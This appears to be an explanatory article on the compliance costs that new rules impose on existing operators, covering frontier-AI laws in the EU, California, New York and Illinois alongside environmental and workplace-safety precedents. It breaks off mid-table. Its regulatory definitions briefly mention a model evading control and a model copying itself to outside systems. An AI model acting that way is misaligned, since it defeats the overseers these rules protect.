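# Compliance cost gaps when new safety rules take effect for existing AI operators

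## What a compliance cost gap is and which AI developers face one

A compliance cost gap is the money and time that a firm already in business needs to meet a new rule. The problem arises whenever a government regulates something people already do. When a new safety rule for trucks or hospital wards takes effect, some operators already comply, while others need years of work. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face this problem. The European Union's safety duties for them began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow in January 2027.

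An existing operator is a firm already doing the regulated activity when the new rule takes effect. Its compliance gap is the difference between what it does now and what the rule requires, and its compliance cost gap is the money and time it must spend to close that difference. Analysts measure a rule's cost against a baseline, which is what operators would do without the rule. This baseline differs slightly from current practice because some operators would have changed their practices anyway.

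Regulators would like to know how large an industry's gaps are, what closing them costs, and whether the operators with the largest gaps are the ones that later fail to comply. The last answer would be the most useful, because an agency with few inspectors could then start with the operators most likely to fail to comply. It is also the hardest to find, and reading the rule isn't enough to find it.

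### Gaps in practice and gaps in cost

Suppose a town orders every restaurant to fit an automatic fire-suppression system above its stoves, and a noodle bar and a bistro both lack one. The noodle bar is in a new building with a suitable duct and water line, so installation takes a day and costs $3,000. The bistro is in an old house with a shared chimney, so it has to rebuild the duct, close for three weeks and pay $40,000. (The figures are invented.) Both restaurants have the same gap in practice, one missing system, but the bistro's cost gap is about thirteen times as large, even before counting its lost trade.

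Those are one-time costs. If the system also needs a $400 inspection every year, each restaurant pays another $4,000 over ten years. An estimate that covered only installation would leave out more than half of the noodle bar's ten-year cost but only about a tenth of the bistro's.

The cost of an order also depends on what the operator would have had to do without it. If the noodle bar's insurer was going to require a suppression system at the next renewal, the town's order adds little more than the cost of doing the work a few months early. Its kitchen is still as far from compliance as the bistro's on the day the order takes effect.

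### The rules for frontier AI

The three state laws define their main terms in almost the same words. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk, which the laws aim to address, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The central document is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written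 policy for assessing and limiting those risks. The definitions appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the EU AI Act's safety duties bind any company that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model it deploys in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act's term for such a model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

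| Rule | Covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | Providers of models at or above 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Duties Aug 2, 2025; enforcement powers Aug 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Model evaluations, outside evaluators, security goal, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Aug 2025 | None of its own; fines come under the AI Act |
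| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Jan 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | As California, but a framework "in detail" and incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Jan 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
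| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; annual third-party audit | Jan 1, 2027; framework and audit Jan 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, internal checking team, outside auditor, board committee | Team and auditor by Dec 31, 2026; minimum internal controls by Jan 31, 2027 | None |

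In Europe, the duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first tool and keeps these powers for cases where talks are not enough. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives €15 million as the alternative to the 3% cap on fines. Three percent of turnover equals €15 million at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the cap for any larger company.

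The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific tasks. Signatories must protect their models against at least non-state outside attackers and insider threats, which include a model copying itself to outside systems. They must give evaluators adequate access, with at least twenty business days recommended before release, and use independent outside evaluators unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer." Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

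A company that declines to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties and show some other way that it does. It could do so, for example, by "carrying out a gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the Code's, according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted by Kodama and Chen. The developer itself would then be measuring something close to the compliance gap.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Its differences from California's law look minor. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The shorter deadline for reporting incidents is probably the more demanding change. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the 72 hours can start once the developer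 has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which may be well before anyone is sure. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

From 2028, Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an outside party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's framework and transparency section. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

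As with the two kitchens, the size of a gap in practice can differ from the cost of closing it. A developer that has never filed a disclosure statement lacks an entire required document, but a small legal team could probably assemble the company names, addresses, owners and contacts it requires in days. Another developer may have a long published framework that omits one topic, the risk from using its own models internally. That gap looks smaller, but filling it could take new tests, new monitoring and new staff.

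Most of the states' requirements also recur. Developers write the first framework and set up an incident channel once. They must then review the framework every year, publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarize internal-use risk every three months, renew their disclosure statements and, in Illinois, undergo the audit. New York and Illinois also charge large developers a share of the state's cost of running the law. A company that releases several models a year pays for a report each time, so two developers with identical frameworks can have quite different annual costs.

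The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for them. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion, while the European ceiling is 3%. The comparison is rough because a company can be fined for more than one violation. New York and Illinois can charge a further $1,000 for each day without a current disclosure statement.

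Law firms disagree about when incident reporting starts in Illinois. A table in the National Law Review (2026) lists January 1, 2028 as the start date for incident reporting, transparency reports and whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists incident reports after the words "beginning January 1, 2028," although the same sentence includes the disclosure statement, which the firm elsewhere dates to 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit.

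The statute supports Morrison Foerster. The Illinois General Assembly made the Act effective on January 1, 2027 and wrote a 2028 start into two duties, the framework in section 10(a) and the audit in section 10(d). Section 15, on incidents, has no start date of its own, so incident reporting begins with the Act in 2027. By the same reasoning transparency reports do too, which produces an oddity: during 2027 a large developer's reports must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet oblige it to have. (California and New York do.)

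The Illinois agency's first public summary of incidents is due by January 1, 2029, while California and New York each scheduled theirs for one year after their laws took effect. Perhaps some drafters expected the Illinois law to take effect in 2028. But this is weak evidence against the effective-date clause, and a large developer that relied on a 2028 date would risk a penalty.

Summaries can also be wrong about thresholds. New York's amended act has no $100 million computing-cost test or 100-person harm threshold, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as having both.

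The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI), which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what an auditor must test. The deadlines came later, after a meeting with the companies about carrying out the Accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. It said only that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date.

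Even a voluntary commitment with no penalties complicates the baseline, because an analyst has to decide how much of it to count as something the companies would have done anyway. If all six companies hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, part of what Illinois will require in 2028 will already be in place, though testing whether safety controls work is a different job from checking compliance with a statute.

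The same question applies to the frameworks. The California and New York acts both include a legislative finding that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all with consistent or sufficient information. Each new law also adds to the earlier ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects programs built for California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, with the audit as the significant new obligation. This is a law firm's judgment without figures, but the overlap between the texts makes it believable.

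### Which companies the rules reach

No statute names a company, but Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, "and others," as developers under both the California and the EU rules, and name the same four among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance by other means. The EU's powers apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regardless of where they are headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Illinois bill's sponsor described its targets as companies developing models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Reuters lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker, and its signature does not show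 that it has crossed any of the legal thresholds.

Firmer lists of covered developers should come in 2027, since New York and Illinois must each publish the names of large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Until then, outsiders have to infer who is covered. Revenue is fairly easy to establish, but the computing used for a particular model often is not. California's legislature has told the state's Department of Technology that when it recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could check that a developer meets them. The group is small on any reading of the definitions, with the National Law Review putting it at "only a handful" of developers, so regulators will have few cases to study when they ask which gaps lead to failures.

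## How a new rule opens a gap for firms already operating

### Where gaps come from

Lawmakers often deliberately set a standard above common practice, so an operator that met every earlier rule falls short when the new one takes effect. The Illinois audit requirement will create this kind of gap in 2028, since neither California nor New York requires large AI developers to hire an outside party to check their compliance.

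Even a modest standard can be expensive for an operator whose plant or product already exists. Stavins (2005) points out in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that firms can usually fit pollution controls more cheaply while building a plant than afterwards. AI developers seem better placed when they run a model on their own servers, because they can often change its safeguards within days. But a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can't call back the copies people have downloaded, and one that kept no records of its training data may be unable to reconstruct those records.

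Some operators never met the old rule. If a town has long required a fire extinguisher in every kitchen and now adds an alarm, a restaurant without an extinguisher has to buy both, and part of its bill comes from the old rule. For AI developers, the old rule is often a policy they wrote themselves. Kodama and Chen note that California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that followed its voluntary policy loosely has to bring its practice in line with it. An outsider who compares the published policy with the statute won't see that part of the gap.

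Sometimes a duty stays the same but becomes precise only later, when a regulator publishes the details. For the AI Act's safety duties, those details came in the Code of Practice. The Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the Code, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the Commission published it on July 10. A provider that had guessed wrong about the details then had 23 days to change course before the duties began, though the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents in November, three months after the duties began.

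A firm can also become covered by growing, without any change in the law. For example, a frontier developer might have revenue of $450 million in 2028 and $600 million in 2029 (invented figures). The state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so on January 1, 2030 it would become a large developer and need a framework, a disclosure statement and, in Illinois, an auditor, all at once. The computing threshold can apply even earlier in a company's life, because starting to train a model above it is enough to trigger coverage. Some duties can therefore begin months before the company has anything to sell.

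Finally, a gap can open under an unchanged rule if the activity itself becomes riskier. For example, a levee that must hold back a once-in-a-century flood needs to be higher if floods get worse. Similarly, the Code of Practice, in a passage Kodama and Chen quote, requires a signatory's security goal to take into account "at least the current and expected capabilities of their models." A developer could therefore keep its security unchanged and fall out of compliance as its models improve. Gaps of this kind reopen after an operator has paid to close them, so a one-time cost estimate will miss much of the expense.

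### The case for relief

Lawmakers have several ways to spare existing operators some of this cost. They can grandfather existing operators, exempting them temporarily or permanently. They can phase duties in, as Illinois did by starting its framework and audit requirements a year after the rest of its Act. An agency can waive a duty for a single operator, as the European AI Office may do for a model above the EU threshold. Lawmakers can also move the deadline for everyone, as Congress did for railroads that had not finished installing automatic braking. Lawyers call these measures transition relief, a term that also covers paying operators for their losses, as Masur and Nash (2010) explain.

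Stavins gives three reasons why such relief is so common in American environmental law: retrofitting costs more in the short term, people think it unfair to change the rules midway, and politics favors existing plants over future ones. He doubts the fairness argument, because newcomers who face the stricter standard are unlikely to think it fair. The political reason is easier to document. Owners of existing equipment can organize, as California's car owners did in the 1960s when they defeated a requirement to retrofit their cars. Future buyers of new cars had no such group. A strict standard that applies only to newcomers also helps existing firms by raising the cost of entering their market, so an industry's demand for relief is poor evidence that retrofitting is expensive.

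Shavell (2008) argues for relief on cost-benefit grounds rather than fairness or politics. A firm that complied with the old rule must pay to adjust to the new one, and the change adds only the improvement over what past compliance already achieved. In an invented example, a standard filter costs $10 million and stops 80% of a factory's soot, while a better one costs $12 million and stops 90%. A company planning a factory can stop the extra 10% for an extra $2 million. The owner of an existing factory has to throw away a working filter and spend $12 million for the same 10%. If that improvement is worth $5 million to the public, the law should require the better filter only in new factories.

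### The case against it

The best-known argument against relief is that it weakens firms' reason to prepare before a rule arrives. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treats uncertainty about government action as similar to other business uncertainty. Governments normally leave firms to bear such risks, which gives firms a reason to prepare.

A company building a factory shortly before a possible new rule will buy the standard filter for $10 million if it expects an exemption, saving $2 million over the better filter. If it expects no exemption, it risks having to spend another $12 million later, so the better filter is cheaper on average whenever the company puts the chance of the rule above one in six.

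Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits Kaplow with overturning the conventional view. In Adler's summary, Kaplow's argument depends on the new rule being a good one and on markets, especially insurance, working well enough to spread the losses of firms that a change in the law hits hard. The case for some relief is stronger where insurance for regulatory risk doesn't exist.

Shavell and Kaplow disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Shavell's comparison is about existing factories, while Kaplow's is about what companies will build if they know in advance how the government will treat them. A government could follow Shavell if it regulated an industry only once and by surprise, but if it expects to regulate the same firms repeatedly, it has to worry about what each exemption leads them to expect. AI developers face this kind of repeated regulation, with new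 laws taking effect in 2025, 2026 and 2027.

Relief can be designed to reward preparation. Stavins mentions the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which offered a less strict nitrogen-oxide standard to plants that adopted controls early. Ordinary grandfathering instead gives easier terms to operators based on their age.

### Why old plants stay open

Relief also changes what firms do after the rule takes effect. Stavins explains this with a simple model of a company that owns machines. Each machine earns a yearly net revenue, NR, before maintenance, and maintenance costs, C(t), rise with its age t. In a competitive industry the company keeps a machine until the age T at which maintenance uses up all the revenue, so that C(T) = NR. Companies build new machines as long as the profit over a machine's life covers its purchase price M, and competition pushes revenue down to the point where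 it only just does:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt = M

Here r is the interest rate. A standard that applies only to new machines raises M. Nobody will build a new machine until NR also rises, and a higher NR keeps the old machines profitable for longer.

Suppose, ignoring interest, that a plant's yearly maintenance cost starts at zero and rises by $1 million every year. The owner of a $200 million plant would then replace it after 20 years. If a rule adds $88 million of pollution equipment to new plants only, the owner would replace the old plant after 24 years instead. Suppose also that the old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, while a replacement would emit 4 without the rule and 3 with it. Keeping the old plant four more years adds 24 units of pollution. The rule makes the replacement cleaner by one unit a year, so offsetting the added pollution takes 24 years.

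The studies Stavins surveys partly support the theory. They confirm that age-based standards delay the replacement of equipment and raise the total cost of reducing pollution, but only some find that environmental progress slowed. Stavins expects the worst results where equipment wears out or becomes outdated slowly, as with power plants and buildings.

### New Source Review and the nuclear backfit rule

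New Source Review, a part of the US Clean Air Act that dates from the 1970s, is the standard example of this gap. A company that builds a large new source of air pollution needs a permit and modern pollution controls. An existing plant needs neither until its owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. Supporters expected pollution to fall as cleaner plants replaced old ones.

Many old coal-fired power stations and oil refineries kept running far beyond their normal lifespan and caused a disproportionate share of air pollution in most regions, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. The Center partly blames the Environmental Protection Agency for enforcing the program unevenly and broadly interpreting the program's exception for routine maintenance, repair and replacement. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration began a concerted effort against owners who were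 upgrading old plants illegally.

Stavins's model identifies the exemption as the cause, while the Center's history attributes the problem to weak enforcement. If the history is right, a firmer limit on what counted as "routine" could have saved the program. The exemption and the weak enforcement probably made each other worse. The exemption made an old plant worth more than its machinery, which gave its owner a reason to rebuild it piece by piece and call the work maintenance. A regulator that grandfathers existing operators therefore has to state clearly how much change ends the exemption and enforce that limit.

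By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, makes the agency justify a new requirement before imposing it on a plant that already has a license. Under the version the Commission adopted in 1988, its staff must show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the cost.

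This is close to Shavell's comparison of added benefit with the cost of adjusting, and the agency must make the comparison itself. But the Commission can skip the cost test when a reactor doesn't meet its license or the existing regulations, so an operator that never complied with the old rule can't object to the expense of catching up. The Commission also doesn't weigh cost when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when it redefines what adequate protection means. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let cost influence those decisions.

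Unlike New Source Review, the backfit rule lets a regulator require improvements at old plants without waiting for their owners to modify them. Its weakness is that the regulator must first show a substantial benefit. The benefit of preventing a very rare accident is hard to quantify, so the regulator may have to leave a real hazard in place.

### The AI Act's later deadline for older models

The AI Act also treats older and newer products differently. *Article 111, EU AI Act* gives providers until August 2, 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the market before August 2, 2025. Models released later have no such grace period.

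The EU has since changed several of the Act's dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, but the deadline for older models is still August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's updated timeline. The large postponement was for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for hiring, education and law enforcement. Most of their obligations moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

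That postponement illustrates Kaplow's worry. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money on compliance, while those that had waited got another sixteen months. The delay had a good reason, since the European technical standards were late and firms could not be sure what to build, but firms still learned from it that waiting can save money.

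Existing high-risk systems get more generous relief, because the Act applies to most of them only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if one unit is lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model get the same relief. This gives suppliers a reason to release a first unit before the deadline.

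The two-year grace period probably helps the leading AI developers little. It covers existing models rather than companies, so a provider still had to comply for each new model. These companies also replace their models quickly, whereas a power station can run for decades, so Stavins's problem of old equipment that is never retired should be much milder here. The period matters more to a provider that keeps selling a model from 2024.

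A version of the New Source Review problem remains, because developers often build a new release by training an old model further. The sentence in Article 111 that sets the 2027 deadline doesn't specify how much additional training makes a model new. The American state laws raise a similar question, because a model already in use when a law takes effect needs no transparency report until its developer changes it substantially. A developer that wants to avoid the work has an incentive to describe its updates as small.

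### How computing thresholds affect coverage

Both the European and the American rules use training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be. New figures from Anthropic suggest that this proxy is weak. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in all three state laws, and many with considerably fewer.

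The state laws count later fine-tuning too, so a model's total is the right figure to compare with their threshold. Anthropic's number seems to be that total. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the number includes post-training, the stage after the main training run. The laws may still cover Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to the post, infers that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

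Nesov's reply also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a rule covers a model. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first models in the Claude Opus 4 series, which would put them well above the threshold. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the estimates for several later models in the series to below the threshold.

The disclosure matters more for individual models. California requires a framework for a large developer's "frontier models" and reports of incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models," according to the statute as quoted by Kodama and Chen. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model under that law, even if its developer is a frontier developer. In Europe, the same model would be at five times the threshold. New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions as California, so the same distinction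 probably applies there. A developer's yearly cost in the three states therefore depends on how many of its models cross the threshold, which for Anthropic may be only a few.

Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing, so a firm's models can become more dangerous while staying below the computing threshold that would bring the firm under the rules. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, a count of the calculations used in training, could miss capable models if used alone, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵,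 the European figure.

McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he cannot see their data. A company deserves some credit for asking for a rule that would cost it more than its rivals. The most useful part for outsiders is Anthropic's admission about its own models, which it had commercial reasons to keep secret.

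Replacing computing with another training measure would not necessarily help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training (lower is better). Kaplan objects that post-training can make a model much more capable while its loss stays the same. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

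| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the most capable of the four.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework for a federal law keeps a test of model size. It would cover a developer of very large models if the developer has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales. Under the state laws, such a laboratory stays in the lighter tier until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, however capable its models are by then.

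## How regulators estimate the gap before a rule takes effect

US federal agencies must publish a cost estimate for any rule with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more. They do this before anyone has complied, so they must estimate from current practice how far operators fall short and what catching up would cost.

### The standard calculation

An agency first sorts operators into groups that resemble one another, such as small foundries and large ones. For each group it multiplies the number of operators (N) by their average shortfall from the standard (S) and by the yearly cost of closing one unit of that shortfall (U). It then adds up the groups:

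C = Σ (N × S × U)

The unit can be a missing employee, an hour of nursing care or a worker who breathes too much dust. One-time costs need an extra step, because a machine bought this year will serve for several years. The agency converts the purchase price K into equal yearly payments over the machine's life of n years, at an interest rate r:

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

In 2013, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, proposed a stricter limit on silica dust. It priced an enclosed cab, which keeps dust away from the driver of a vehicle such as a front-end loader, at $15,165. Spread over five years at a rate of 7%, that comes to $3,699 a year. Running the cab costs another $5,308 a year, so the purchase is less than half of the yearly total of about $9,000.

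Here is an invented example with no one-time costs. A new rule requires ten trained safety staff at every plant, and each post costs $100,000 a year. The industry has five plants, with 10, 9, 8, 5 and 2 trained staff.

| Trained staff now | Posts missing | Yearly cost of reaching 10 | Yearly cost if the agency assumes every plant already has 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 9 | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
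| 8 | 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 5 | 5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | 8 | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **16** | **$1.6 million** | **$1.3 million** |

An agency that knew only the average shortfall, 3.2 posts, would still get the right total of 5 × 3.2 × $100,000 = $1.6 million, but it would not know that one plant bears half of the cost. Averages are enough to decide whether a rule is worth its cost, but inspectors need the shortfall at each plant to decide where to go first.

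The last column shows what happens if an older rule already required five trained staff. Many agencies then use a full-compliance baseline, meaning they assume that everyone obeys the old rule and charge the new one only for what it adds. The total falls to $1.3 million. The plant with two staff still has to hire eight people, but the agency puts three of them down to the old rule. The whole $300,000 reduction comes from the plant that is furthest behind, so this baseline understates the gap for the operator most likely to struggle. (Whether that plant hires anyone also depends on the expected penalty.)

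### Where the inputs come from

Agencies rarely have a complete count, so they combine sources. According to the D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court that upheld the final silica rule, OSHA's sources for foundries were its own site visits, enforcement data and other inspection reports, state programs, technical literature and survey data from the American Foundry Society. OSHA had much less data on hydraulic fracturing, where it had only recently recognized the hazard. Those data showed that the vast majority of firms were over the new limit, and OSHA gave them five years to comply.

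Even a direct measurement of the gap involves assumptions. The silica limit applies to the average over an eight-hour shift, but only 43% of OSHA's samples from construction sites ran longer than six hours. OSHA assumed that workers breathed no silica during unsampled hours, which lowers the measured gap if work continued after the sampler stopped. The court accepted the assumption, partly because OSHA's inspectors make it too when they check compliance.

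The agency also has to estimate how much of the new rule operators already follow, and an error can make its cost estimate too high or too low. From a government survey, OSHA estimated that 56% of the construction workers who would need respirators under the proposed rule already wore them, and it counted no respirator costs for those workers. For air monitoring, it had only a 1988 survey, which suggested that about a third of employers already did it. According to its *Summary of Major PRA-related Public Comments from FEA Chapter V* (2016), OSHA thought the survey unreliable, asked for better evidence, received none and assumed that no employers monitored. If the 1988 figure was roughly right, OSHA overstated the industry's monitoring costs by nearly half.

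Unit costs come from equipment vendors, product literature and experts. OSHA first estimated that a day of air sampling by an industrial hygienist, a specialist in workplace hazards, would cost $500. Replies to that estimate ranged from $500 or less (a union federation and the sand producers) through $1,700 (the foundries) to $3,200 (a consultant for the chemical industry). OSHA's contractor then telephoned seven hygienists, whose answers averaged $2,112. The interviews suggested that the replies varied so much because people had been pricing different jobs. A first survey of an unfamiliar site needs more time and a more senior person than a routine return visit, so OSHA replaced its single figure with two.

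Operators can also measure their own gaps. An airline that sets up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards, typically begins with a gap analysis, listing the required elements it lacks. Similarly, an organization using the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, describes its present practices in a "current profile" and its goals in a "target profile," then plans how to get from one to the other.

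Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must score themselves against 110 security requirements and submit the score to the Pentagon, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A contractor that scores below 110 must write a plan for meeting the remaining requirements.

Scores like these cost a regulator little and can cover every operator, which no inspection program does. But operators grade themselves, and they have a reason to be generous when a low score could lose them business. The Department began its certification program to move away from this kind of "self-attestation." A score also measures how far an operator's practices fall short, but not how much it would cost to close the gap.

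### The silica rule

Crystalline silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete, and breathing its dust can cause silicosis, an incurable lung disease. In 2013 OSHA proposed to lower the limit for most workplaces outside construction from 100 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. It put the cost of complying for "general industry," which includes foundries, potteries and concrete works, at $132.5 million a year. URS Corporation's *Critique of OSHA’s Cost Models for the Proposed Crystalline Silica Standard* (2014) put it at $4.7 billion, about 35 times as much. URS is an engineering firm, and a panel of the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, paid for its work.

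Part of the dispute was about the baseline. OSHA left out whatever employers would have to spend to meet the old limit, reasoning that they were already required to meet it. But OSHA excluded more than the last column of the five-plant table does. About 122,500 workers in general industry were above the proposed limit, and some 81,000 of them were above the old one too. The *Preliminary Letter Report* (2014) by Environomics, an economic consultancy working for the same panel, pointed out that OSHA had priced dust controls only for the 41,500 workers between the two limits and had counted no dust-control costs at all for the other 81,000.

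In the five-plant example, this means ignoring the plant with two staff. The approach makes sense only if an employer who fixes an old violation ends up below the new limit at no extra cost. Environomics found this implausible. OSHA assumed that employers would meet the new limit as cheaply as possible, stopping just under 50, so the same employers would be unlikely to go further than the old one required.

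OSHA improved its estimate in the 2016 final rule by dividing the cost for these workers evenly between the old limit and the new one. As the D.C. Circuit recounts, workers above the old limit averaged about 300 micrograms, far above it. Reducing their exposure takes substantial equipment such as local exhaust ventilation, which pulls dust away at its source and accounts for most of the expense. The drop from 300 to the old limit of 100 is also larger than the drop from 100 to the new limit of 50, both in micrograms and as a percentage.

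URS had argued the opposite, that costs climb steeply as dust levels fall. Industry representatives told it that a dust level of 50 would be at least five times as hard to reach as 100 in many workplaces. If so, most of the cost belongs to the new rule. The even split lies between these positions and was clearly better than an estimate of zero. The court described it as an assumption, but one with enough evidence behind it.

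Applied to the plant with two trained staff, the possible treatments give these totals:

| How the agency treats the plant with two staff | Cost counted for that plant | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the whole gap | $800,000 | $1.6 million |
| Assumes it already has five | $500,000 | $1.3 million |
| Splits its cost evenly between old and new rules (final silica rule) | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
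| Leaves it out (proposed silica rule) | $0 | $0.8 million |

The same five plants can therefore cost $1.6 million or half of that, with no disagreement about staffing or salaries.

### How much of the silica dispute was about the baseline

The baseline explains little of the 35-fold difference. In OSHA's spreadsheets, URS Corporation found a cost estimate that was not in the agency's published tables. It covered bringing every workplace from its actual dust level down to the new limit, and came to $249 million a year, including shipyards and boatbuilders. That is about $100 million more than the published estimate of $147 million for the same industries.

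URS's own estimate from actual dust levels was $6.1 billion. Environomics' *Re-Estimated Benefits and Costs of OSHA’s Proposed General Industry Standard* (2016) divides this into $1.4 billion to reach the old limit and $4.7 billion to go from the old limit to the new one. Even when both sides start from actual dust levels, their estimates differ by a factor of about 25. The true difference is a little larger because URS left out shipyards and several other industries. Most of the dispute was about how many controls employers would need, how large the controls had to be and what they cost.

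Environomics divided up the disagreement differently. It listed how much each correction would multiply OSHA's $147 million:

| Correction to OSHA's estimate | Multiplies cost by |
|---|---|
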